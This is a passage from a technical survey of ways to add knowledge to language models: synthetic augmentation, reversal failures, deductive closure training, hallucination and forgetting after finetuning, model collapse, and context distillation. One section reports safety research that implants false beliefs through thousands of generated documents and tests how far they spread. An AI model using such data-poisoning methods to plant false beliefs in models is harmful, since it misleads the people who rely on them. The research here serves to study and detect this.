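Models trained in the ordinary way scored near zero on reversals, even though most other facts appeared in both directions, giving the models many examples of the general rule. In the three-token dataset, the training data contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sequences and lacked only the reversals of 200 facts.

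The last column shows that, in all three datasets, a model learned to produce the source only if it sometimes had to predict it. Ma and colleagues' Identity Bridge is consistent with this, because its questions also have the wife's name as an answer.

A further test showed the same limit without any reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model to fill in the first two parts of "A > B" but never B, which was visible in every example. The model then scored 0% when it had to complete "A >" with B, even though it had read that exact sequence in training.

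When developers finetune on generated questions and answers, they often compute the loss only on the answer, so the model isn't trained to produce a name that appears only in the question. For example, "What is Daphne Barrington known for?" trains the model to produce the film she is known for. A developer who also wants the model to produce her name needs a question that asks for it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared how models store a fact and its reversal. For 20 facts, they recorded the model's internal state at the point where it predicts the answer in each direction, and measured the angle between the two states. If the model stored both directions as one fact, the states should be unusually close. They were far apart, and in BERT the reversal was about as distant from the forward fact as an unrelated fact was.

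The states for a fact and its reversal could be far apart but still differ in a consistent way. To test this, they subtracted the state for each reversal from the state for its forward fact, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the models trained on blanked copies, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from an unrelated fact. In BERT, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same source.

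These results suggest that the models store the two directions separately, but the classifier could find only linear patterns, so a more complicated rule might exist. The models did learn more than an association between two names, since they never answered "femp" when the prompt was "glon are more dangerous than", which gets the fact backwards. They had also never trained on the exact form of the reversed question, so Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that one could call the behaviour a kind of inference.

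Augmentation trains on the reversed sentence itself, so it is even less likely to teach a model how the two directions are connected. The model's answers in the two directions could then become inconsistent after an update. If Bob replaces Alice as head of purchasing and the company finetunes the model on "The head of purchasing is now Bob", the model may still answer "purchasing" when asked what Alice runs. To prevent this, the generator would have to write the update in both directions as well.

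### Reasoning from implanted facts

AI safety researchers use a closely related method, synthetic document finetuning, to make a model treat a chosen statement as true. A language model writes thousands of documents that take the statement for granted, and the researchers finetune a model on them. The statement is usually false, which helps separate inference from recall, because pretraining can't have taught the model what follows from it. If the model draws those conclusions, they must come from the documents or from reasoning about them.

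Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a detailed description of a world in which a chosen statement is true. A model extracts key facts from the description, lists types of document that might mention each fact, generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. In the main experiments, they finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each statement. They use "belief" loosely, to mean that a model behaves consistently with a statement in many contexts.

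Their twelve false statements ranged from invented news to absurdities, such as the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are. They tested each in four ways:

- multiple-choice questions about details of the false story
- multiple-choice questions that offer both the true and the false version
- open questions on the topic
- a request to read descriptions of both versions and reason about which is more likely

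The finetuned models accepted most of the false statements, but the last test became harder to pass as the statements became less plausible. One model was trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the real inverse square law. It used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but identified that law as false when shown both descriptions.

The physics problem involves some real inference, since the model had to use the stored law in a calculation. But the new law had not replaced the old one, and which one the model used depended on how the question was phrased. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of these results, argues that measurement is the main problem in this field, because a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check.

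Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more directly how far an implanted fact reaches. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. Their questions concern matters that the fact affects without mentioning it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they look like this:

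| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Advise a commercial bakery on safety rules for heat |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from assumptions) | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |

Slocum and colleagues explain that a model can answer the last question in line with the false claim only if it reasons that hotter ovens wear out at a different rate. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers skipped unclear answers.

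The finetuned models applied the false facts in all three tests, except for the most absurd ones in the practical tasks. A model trained on the inverse cube law even used it when estimating the chance of finding planets around other stars. The finetuned models did about as well as models that had the false fact in their prompt. The scores for recent events are harder to interpret, because the unmodified model often treated the false version as plausible.

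AlphaEdit, a method that changes specific weights to replace one association with another, did badly. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but left the rest as it was, which is roughly how a model would behave if it had only stored an answer.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At the low end, the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Paraphrases were enough for direct questions about the fact, but results on causal implications and Fermi estimates improved substantially as the prompts became more varied. Wang and colleagues had found paraphrases nearly as good as documents, but they used the test that shows the model both versions, which doesn't require it to work out further consequences.

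Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force a model to integrate the fact they describe with what it already knows. Another explanation is that diverse documents state more of the fact's consequences. Among 40,000 texts about hot ovens, some may well discuss maintenance costs or kitchen safety, and the model could recall those passages. In one of the paper's examples, a model that believed traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence recommended psychology courses for a finance degree. In support, it cited an invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a 23% improvement at a hedge fund, all of which it could have recalled from the original description.

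To tell inference from recall, researchers would have to remove every training document that touches on the tested consequence. That check would also settle the leakage argument. Some evidence already suggests that the models do more than recall. The training documents were in English, but the models gave answers in line with the false fact just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The practical tasks also differ a lot from the training documents. A model that had only stored sentences would have difficulty with both the other languages and the practical tasks.

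More reasoning at question time didn't lead the models back to the truth. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but this had almost no effect on its answers. It switched between the implanted fact and the true one during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, so it was reasoning from the implanted fact and rarely questioning it. This is reassuring for a developer who adds true documents, because a reasoning model should build on what it learned in finetuning, but it would build on a false inference just as readily.

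The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained a classifier on the model's internal states to pick out false statements on topics it had not seen. The classifier identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about events shortly before. It therefore mostly failed to distinguish plausible new facts from ordinary knowledge, and most corporate documents contain such facts.

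The amount of text used limits how far these results apply to augmentation. Each fact took about 20 million tokens, in documents of about 500 tokens each, and the text cost about $80 to generate. SPA used 600,000 tokens per Wikipedia passage, about a thirty-third as much. Models began to adopt implanted facts after one to five million tokens, and absurd facts needed more. A true fact that contradicts nothing should need less, but a few rephrasings are unlikely to have effects as broad.

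*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that distance from the training topic also matters for opinions. After models were finetuned on liberal or conservative conversations, their answers shifted less on questions further from the topics of those conversations, though the shift still affected later tasks.

### Training on thousands of facts

These experiments measured how much models used the particular facts they were trained on, so they can't show whether the skill carries over to new facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about many false facts. Each document followed a prompt stating its fact, and the loss covered only the document. They then put a new false fact in the prompt and asked the model questions about it.

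An answer counted as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as separate models, each trained on 10,000 documents about the one fact being tested. It did worse on events after its training data ended and on questions that assumed the true version of a fact. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier.

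Here, training on generated text carried over to facts outside the training data. But the new fact was in the prompt, so the model was learning to treat the prompt as its own knowledge and made little use of its ability to infer from its weights. The result also suggests that the number of different facts matters a great deal. Corpus A in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment repeated one pattern of seven categories fifty times, which may be too narrow to teach a model anything general. A fairer test of whether the skill can transfer would be to augment thousands of different corpora and then test the model on a new one that was not augmented.

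## Measurements of wrong inferences and lost abilities

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts on purpose, but augmentation can do so by accident because the basic recipe doesn't check for wrong inferences such as "Pelds live in the Tolm valley". Finetuning on a narrow set of documents can also make the model worse at recalling old facts or following instructions, because it changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

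### Deductive closure training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to reduce wrong inferences by having the model check its statements before it trained on them. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The method has five steps:

1. Start with seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
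2. For each seed, prompt the model for statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed.
4. Find the most probable way to label all the statements true or false without a logical conflict.
5. Finetune the model on the statements labelled true.

If T is one way of labelling the statements r₁, r₂ and so on with the labels t₁, t₂ and so on, the method chooses:

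p(T) = p(t₁ | r₁) × p(t₂ | r₂) × …

T* = the labelling with the largest c(T) × p(T)

Here c(T) is 1 if the labelling is consistent and 0 if it isn't. A labelling is inconsistent if the seed is true and one of its implications is false, or if the seed and one of its contradictions are both true. If the seed is false, the other statements can have any label, since a false statement can imply a true one.

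Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.2 to the implication "The UK is the birthplace of a music genre popular in Nashville", and 0.9 to the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States".

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | p(T) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.108 | no |
| true | true | false | 0.012 | yes |
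| true | false | true | 0.432 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.048 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.072 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.008 | yes |
| false | false | true | 0.288 | yes |
| false | false | false | 0.032 | yes |

If the model judged each statement separately, it would accept both the seed and its contradiction. The most probable consistent labelling rejects the seed, so the model trains on the American origin instead.

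Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a dataset in which a model has to label claims about people and things as true or false. The model wrote its own seeds, and nobody told it which were correct.

| Method | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| Prompting, no finetuning | 71.7% |
| Finetuning on the seeds the model thought likely | 80.0% |
| Full method | 83.5% |
| Full method without the consistency check | 77.5% |

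The consistency check therefore added about 6 points. The 3.5-point lead over finetuning on seeds alone is less certain, because results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. Part of the gain over prompting may also come from practice, since the training examples, like the test, included claims to verify. On 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the finetuned model labeled both claims true in 19.2% of cases, down from 34.4%.

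When the seeds are new documents that a developer trusts, the method fixes the seed's label as true, and only the second row of the table is consistent. The model's own estimates of what is true no longer affect the result, so the method accepts any implication the generator writes, however unlikely. The only remaining protection is an optional double-check, in which the model gets the seed and the generated statement and decides whether one implies the other.

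Akyürek and colleagues tested this version on MQuAKE, which changes real facts and asks questions whose answers depend on the changed fact and at least one other. For example, a model that learns that the UK has a new prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The best-performing prompts had the model list five related facts before drawing implications.

| Finetuning data | 10 changed facts | 1,000 changed facts |
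|---|---|---|
| The changed facts | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| With implications | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| With implications that use related facts | 41.7% | 12.3% |
| With both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 15.4% |

The gains over plain finetuning were large, but most answers were still wrong, and accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. The scores for ten changes are noisy because each change has only three questions.

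On Berglund and colleagues' reversal data, the method raised accuracy from 2.2% to 48.3% when the model had to name a child given the parent. On reversed facts, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when the training statement had put the name first, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when it had put the description first. The prompt asked for implications in general and gave no example of a reversal. The generator reversed 22% of the parent statements but only 6% of the statements that began with a person's name. Lampinen and colleagues' local prompt includes examples of reversals, which probably explains much of their near-perfect score.

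### When the method is guaranteed to help

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, training on self-generated text can't make the model less likely to answer a question correctly. Let q be the question and p_old the probability that the original model answers it correctly. The assumptions are:

- Whatever seed question led the generator to write q, the model's answer to that seed question is right with probability at least p*.
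- On average, putting a correct seed question and answer in the prompt raises the probability of a correct answer to q to at least p_old / p*.

After training, the model's answers to q match the mix of answers that the generator wrote. Counting only the cases where the seed was right gives a lower bound on the new probability:

p_new ≥ p* × (average probability of a correct answer with a correct seed in the prompt) ≥ p* × (p_old / p*) = p_old

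If p* is 0.8 and the model answers q correctly 40% of the time, a correct seed in the prompt has to raise that rate to at least 50%. The published proposition is that the probability strictly increases, but the proof shows only that it doesn't fall.

The assumptions fail in several common cases. If the model knows little about a topic, p* might be 0.2, and a correct seed would have to make the right answer five times as likely. If the model already answers q correctly more often than p*, the second assumption would require a probability above 1. The second assumption also fails when the seed is unrelated to the question.

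With trusted documents, p* is 1, and the second assumption requires only that the documents in the prompt don't lower accuracy on average. This is easy to satisfy, since the technique relies on models answering better with documents in context. But the proof assumes that the generator wrote the question q, that it wrote unlimited text and that training reproduced its answers exactly. The proposition therefore doesn't cover test questions that the generator didn't write, or damage to unrelated knowledge.

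### How often generated statements are wrong

Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 of the implications and contradictions that Llama-2-7B wrote from true CREAK claims, and found 74 valid. The double-check kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid. This raised the share of valid statements from 74% to 82%, but it removed 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

The MQuAKE implications were much looser. Only 30% followed strictly from the changed fact, or 36% when the model used related facts, although most of the rest were plausible. When told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport, the model wrote that he was born in Finland. Such inferences may still have helped on the test, because a model scores higher on MQuAKE when it connects the new fact to other knowledge. A developer who used this method to add company documents would also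 be training the model on many guesses.

More recent measurements cover generated documents rather than single inferences. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, and used a language model to judge 10,000 documents each from a smaller run, a larger run and real data. The shares with factual errors were 15.09%, 8.65% and 1.81%. About a third of each sample had nothing to check, and among the rest the error rates were about 23%, 13% and 3%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats these figures and attributes the larger run's lower error rate to its extra source data, which gave the generator more factual knowledge and helped it write more relevant documents.

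These rates probably overstate the problem for augmentation, where the generator has instructions to stay with the source text. They also depend on the judge. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of answers about documents, found that two language-model judges agreed 84.8% of the time on whether an answer was at least partly correct.

Text written by the target model can also be inaccurate. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B on human-written conversations and, separately, on a version in which the model's own answers replaced the human ones wherever a question needed factual knowledge. The finetuned models then wrote biographies of 500 real people. About 36% of the claims were correct after training on the human answers and 34% after training on the model's own. Checking the model's answers against Wikipedia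 and removing unsupported claims before training raised the share of correct claims to 42.3%.

### New facts that damage old ones

Finetuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate about other things, even if the facts are correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with questions about real people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in many attempts with different prompts. They finetuned the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

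The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to test questions about other facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. After 50 passes through such a set, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had consistently got right before finetuning.

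Stopping training early avoided nearly all of the harm, but mostly because the model hadn't yet learned the unknown facts. This works for a developer who wants an assistant with a certain style of answer, but not for one who wants to add knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid most of the damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy on known facts left out of the training set fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new ones. To prevent this, they first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy, then trained it on the new facts while penalising it for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Restricting changes to the weights directly worked much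 less well.

They also tested which new facts cause the damage. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, the model made more mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random labels such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. New facts therefore seem to interfere mainly with old facts about similar-looking things, rather than fill up the model's memory. This is a problem for augmentation on ordinary documents, which are full of plausible names.

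Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of questions also matters. They trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as university and subject of study. When every training fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half, and accuracy also fell on questions about other attributes and about real people. Keeping some known facts about the same attribute in the training data reduced the damage, and so did adding a small number of known facts at the end of training. The model's attention to the name in the question had fallen, and the known facts reversed this.

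A developer could apply this by adding questions that the model can already answer, in the same form as the questions about the new documents. Removing unfamiliar facts works for other purposes, but not for this one. When Becker and colleagues removed every claim that Qwen3-4B couldn't reliably recall, the share of correct claims in its biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and the number of correct claims fell by half.

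### Does augmentation risk model collapse?

Model collapse is when models get worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov et al. (2024) finetuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, finetuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Finetuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but it rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When each generation's data also included a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

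They attribute the decline partly to sampling. Anything with a probability below 1/M will probably not appear in a dataset of M examples, so the next model never learns it. Rare things disappear first, and mistakes build up from one model to the next.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the problem is throwing the old data away. They pretrained small models on children's stories for several generations. Test error rose when each new dataset replaced the last, but it stayed level or fell when the new data joined the original stories and all the earlier generated ones. They also analysed a simpler linear model, for which the error after n generations grows roughly as follows:

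| Training data for each generation | Error grows like | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | n | 10 |
| Only generated data, but more of it each time | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| Original data and all generated data | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.5 |

The first two sums grow without limit, while the third never exceeds about 1.64.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment on generated images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the worst scenarios are avoidable, but that the loss of rare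 data is a real threat. Even when the error stops rising, it can remain higher than before. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much generated data leaves a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Augmentation mostly avoids the conditions that cause collapse, because the generator works from the original documents each time and those documents stay in the training set. However, the originals can make up a tiny share of that set. SPA used about 4,000 generated tokens for each original one, which puts the source text far below the 10% that Shumailov and colleagues kept. The more relevant danger is that the generator repeats the main points and skips details, which are the rare data in this case. Full collapse becomes a risk if a developer uses each finetuned model to write the training text for the next.

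### What finetuning does to general ability

Kou and colleagues measured how much general ability models lose when finetuned on questions and answers that a language model wrote from documents. They used two document collections and eight combinations of model and collection. The three general tests were IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge; and MSBench, a set of everyday requests.

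Finetuning Qwen3-4B on 14,258 questions and answers raised its closed-book accuracy on the first collection from 34.3% to 42.4%, but lowered its MMLU score from 65.8% to 8.8%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped replying with the single letter that the test required, as some of Park and colleagues' models did. A model that ignores the requested format is still hard to use.

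Their method, IAR, has three stages. The first trains the model to continue the documents, rebuild them from summaries or outlines, and write them out in full from a short instruction. The second trains it on the questions and answers. The third merges the result with the original model, in its simplest form by going only part of the way from the old weights to the new:

merged weights = original weights + λ × (finetuned weights − original weights)

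With λ = 0.5, for example, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. Kou and colleagues tried twelve ways of merging for each model and chose one using separate validation questions. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on the first collection. The merge chosen for this model kept only the largest 30% of the weight changes.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Document questions | IFEval | MMLU | MSBench |
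|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 87.5% | 74.8% | 84.5% |
| Finetuned on questions and answers | 56.4% | 58.5% | 44.0% | 56.5% |
| First two stages of IAR | 63.9% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 44.5% |
| All three stages | 62.8% | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.5% |

Merging lowered the score on the document questions by 1.1 points and recovered much of the lost ability. The MMLU score returned almost to its original level, but the model was still 20 points worse at following instructions. Across the eight main combinations, all with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, IAR beat plain finetuning by an average of 3.6 points on document questions and 12.1 points on the general tests.

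Some of the gain on document questions came from extra training. When Kou and colleagues ran plain finetuning on as many tokens as the first two stages of IAR use, it beat IAR on one of four combinations (40.4% to 36.5%) and lost on the other three. LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, often preserved general ability better but usually learned less about the documents. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

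General tests can also miss some damage. None of these three would detect the curse of overexposure, in which a model gets worse at using the text it trained on when that text is in its prompt.

### Learning one passage after another

Forgetting is worse when the developer finetunes on documents one at a time as they arrive. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this forgetting by having the model choose which of its layers to update. Their method, SCoL, gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a passage and asks it to list up to ten of its 28 layers. It then finetunes only those layers on implications of the passage, written by a generator trained with SEAL. The updated model gets the next passage.

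To teach the model to choose well, SCoL tries ten lists for each training passage and scores each one:

score = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

It keeps the update with the best score and uses the comparisons to train the model to write better lists. Like SEAL, it requires questions with known answers, although a second version of the score uses only the probability of the text.

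After training, Wang and colleagues tested SCoL on a stream of 100 new SQuAD passages. They measured accuracy on each passage right after its update, and at the end of the stream they measured accuracy on the earlier passages again.

| Method | Straight after the update | At the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| All 100 passages together | 26.52% | 26.52% |
| One passage at a time, all layers eligible | 13.70% | 1.30% |
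| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |

Sequential finetuning removed almost all of the model's ability to answer the questions. The model trained with SCoL did far better, but at the end of the stream it still answered fewer questions correctly than the model that had never trained on the passages. Always updating the last ten layers preserved old answers almost as well, so the learned choice of layers mainly helped the model learn new passages.

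Training on all the passages together also did slightly worse than no training, whereas Zweiger and colleagues got clear gains from 200 passages with the same kind of text. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to training on statements but testing with questions. This result is therefore a weak baseline, and a developer who can keep the old documents and retrain on everything at once may do much better than SCoL.

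SCoL was also tested on long documents, cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens it scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the full text in its prompt. On documents twice as long it scored 37.0%, below the 41.5% from training on each whole document at once. Ordinary sequential finetuning fell to 23.0% on these longer documents. The tests used only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents. SCoL is slow to train because it has to finetune and test a copy of the model for every candidate list, and each passage can be processed only after the previous update finishes.

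## Comparisons with distilling the in-context model directly

With augmentation, a model that has the documents in its prompt writes text, and the target model trains on that text. Context distillation aims at the same result by training a model without the documents (the student) to match the output probabilities of a model that has them (the teacher). Both usually start from the same weights, so the documents are the teacher's only advantage.

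### The objective

At each position in an answer, both models give every token in the vocabulary a probability. Training compares the two sets with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree on every token and grows as they move apart:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

For a document D, a question q and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the loss is the average over the answer:

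L = (1/n) × sum over i of KL(p_T(· | D, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁))

Distillation changes only the student's weights. The teacher and student read the same answer as they predict, so distillation still requires questions and answers about the document, much as Self-QA does. *RoDeL* (2026) therefore treats finetuning on the teacher's words and matching the teacher's probabilities as two possible losses within one method.

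Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "brask" and "florn", and a document states that most pelds eat brask but some eat florn. Asked what a peld eats, the teacher gives "brask" a probability of 0.7 and "florn" 0.3, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.58. A training step of size 1 changes the student's score for "brask" by the target probability minus the student's own. The target is 0.7 when the student is distilled directly from the teacher, and 1 or 0 when it trains on a sampled answer.

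| What the student trains on | Change in the score, student at 0.2 | Change in the score, student at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled answer "brask" (70% of samples) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| The sampled answer "florn" (30% of samples) | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Average over many samples | +0.5 | 0 |
| The teacher's probabilities | +0.5 | 0 |

A student trained repeatedly on the single answer "brask" becomes certain of it, and nothing in the text shows that some pelds eat florn. The last column shows another drawback of sampling: the student already agrees with the teacher, but each sampled answer still moves it away.

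*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) proves that the two averages agree in general. A very large number of sampled answers would therefore convey everything in the teacher's probabilities. The advantage of using the probabilities is that one answer is enough, which should matter most when a developer has few answers per question.

### From style to facts

Context distillation was first used to change a model's behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues distilled a prompt of example conversations to improve the style of a model's answers. Snell, Klein and Zhong distilled detailed task instructions in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues distilled facts in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), matching probabilities on a fixed set of generated texts.

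In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to ordinary documents and compared it with finetuning on generated answers. They used four collections of about 200 documents each, with 1,000 test questions per collection. The model wrote 30 training questions per test question, working only from the documents, and then answered them with the documents in its prompt. Both methods used the same training questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

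| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on generated answers | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Context distillation | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
| No training, with RAG | 86.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 78.6% |

Distillation also scored 5 to 8 points higher than finetuning on two Qwen2.5 models. Finetuning needed about ten times as many training questions to match distillation with 20 training questions per test question. Each distillation step takes longer because the teacher also has to process the answer, but distillation still reached a given accuracy sooner.

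Kujanpää and colleagues sampled more varied answers for distillation than for finetuning. A poor answer does less harm in distillation, because the models only read it and the teacher's probabilities remain the target. When they finetuned on the more varied answers, accuracy fell on all four collections. Answers from a 70B model didn't help Llama much with either method.

Context distillation still needs good generated text. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) found that distillation on synthetic data beat ordinary next-token training in closed-book tests, and that scores rose with more text, more varied text and a stronger generator.

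### Letting the student write

In these experiments the student is trained on answers that another copy of the model wrote. After training, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, where the teacher's original solution doesn't show how to go on from that step.

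On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers:

1. The student answers a question without the document.
2. The teacher, with the document in its prompt, reads the student's answer and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new answers with its updated weights, and the process repeats.

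Training a student on the teacher's answers is called off-policy. Song and Zheng explain that if the student makes a small error at each step, the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not have seen in pretraining. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The baseline was finetuned directly on these pairs. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's prompt contained the article and GPT-5's answer. The test included direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

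| Method | Every detail correct | Correct, with no false statements | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Finetuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The indirect questions come closest to testing inference in this comparison, and on-policy distillation had its largest lead on them. But that lead depended on the teacher having GPT-5's answers. When the teacher had only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% from plain finetuning on the generated pairs.

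On-policy distillation also needs a model that is good at using its prompt. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that it trailed finetuning with a 3B model, but led by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B model. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that had the text in its prompt, a problem Self-QA also has to guard against. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases.

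In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for lessons and instructions instead of documents. In one experiment, a model wrote down lessons from its own attempts at mathematics problems, and a student learned to work without those lessons in its prompt. On-policy distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new problems from 75.0% to 79.7%, compared with 78.5% for off-policy distillation and 77.6% with the lessons in the prompt. On a medical test with an optimised system prompt, Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.3% on-policy and 71.0% off-policy. They compared their method only with other ways of using the context, so the results don't show whether it would beat finetuning on generated text.

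### Why on-policy training can miss new facts

On-policy distillation does worse when a document contains things the student would never guess. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) compared the methods on 20 scientific papers from each of two benchmarks, QASPER and BioASQ, training a separate copy of the model on each paper. The teacher answered 600 to 1,300 generated questions per paper. The QASPER score is F1 on the words of the answer, and the BioASQ score is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer is first on the model's list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

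| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | Qwen3 8B, QASPER | Qwen3 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Finetuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Matching probabilities on the same answers | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
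| No training, document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

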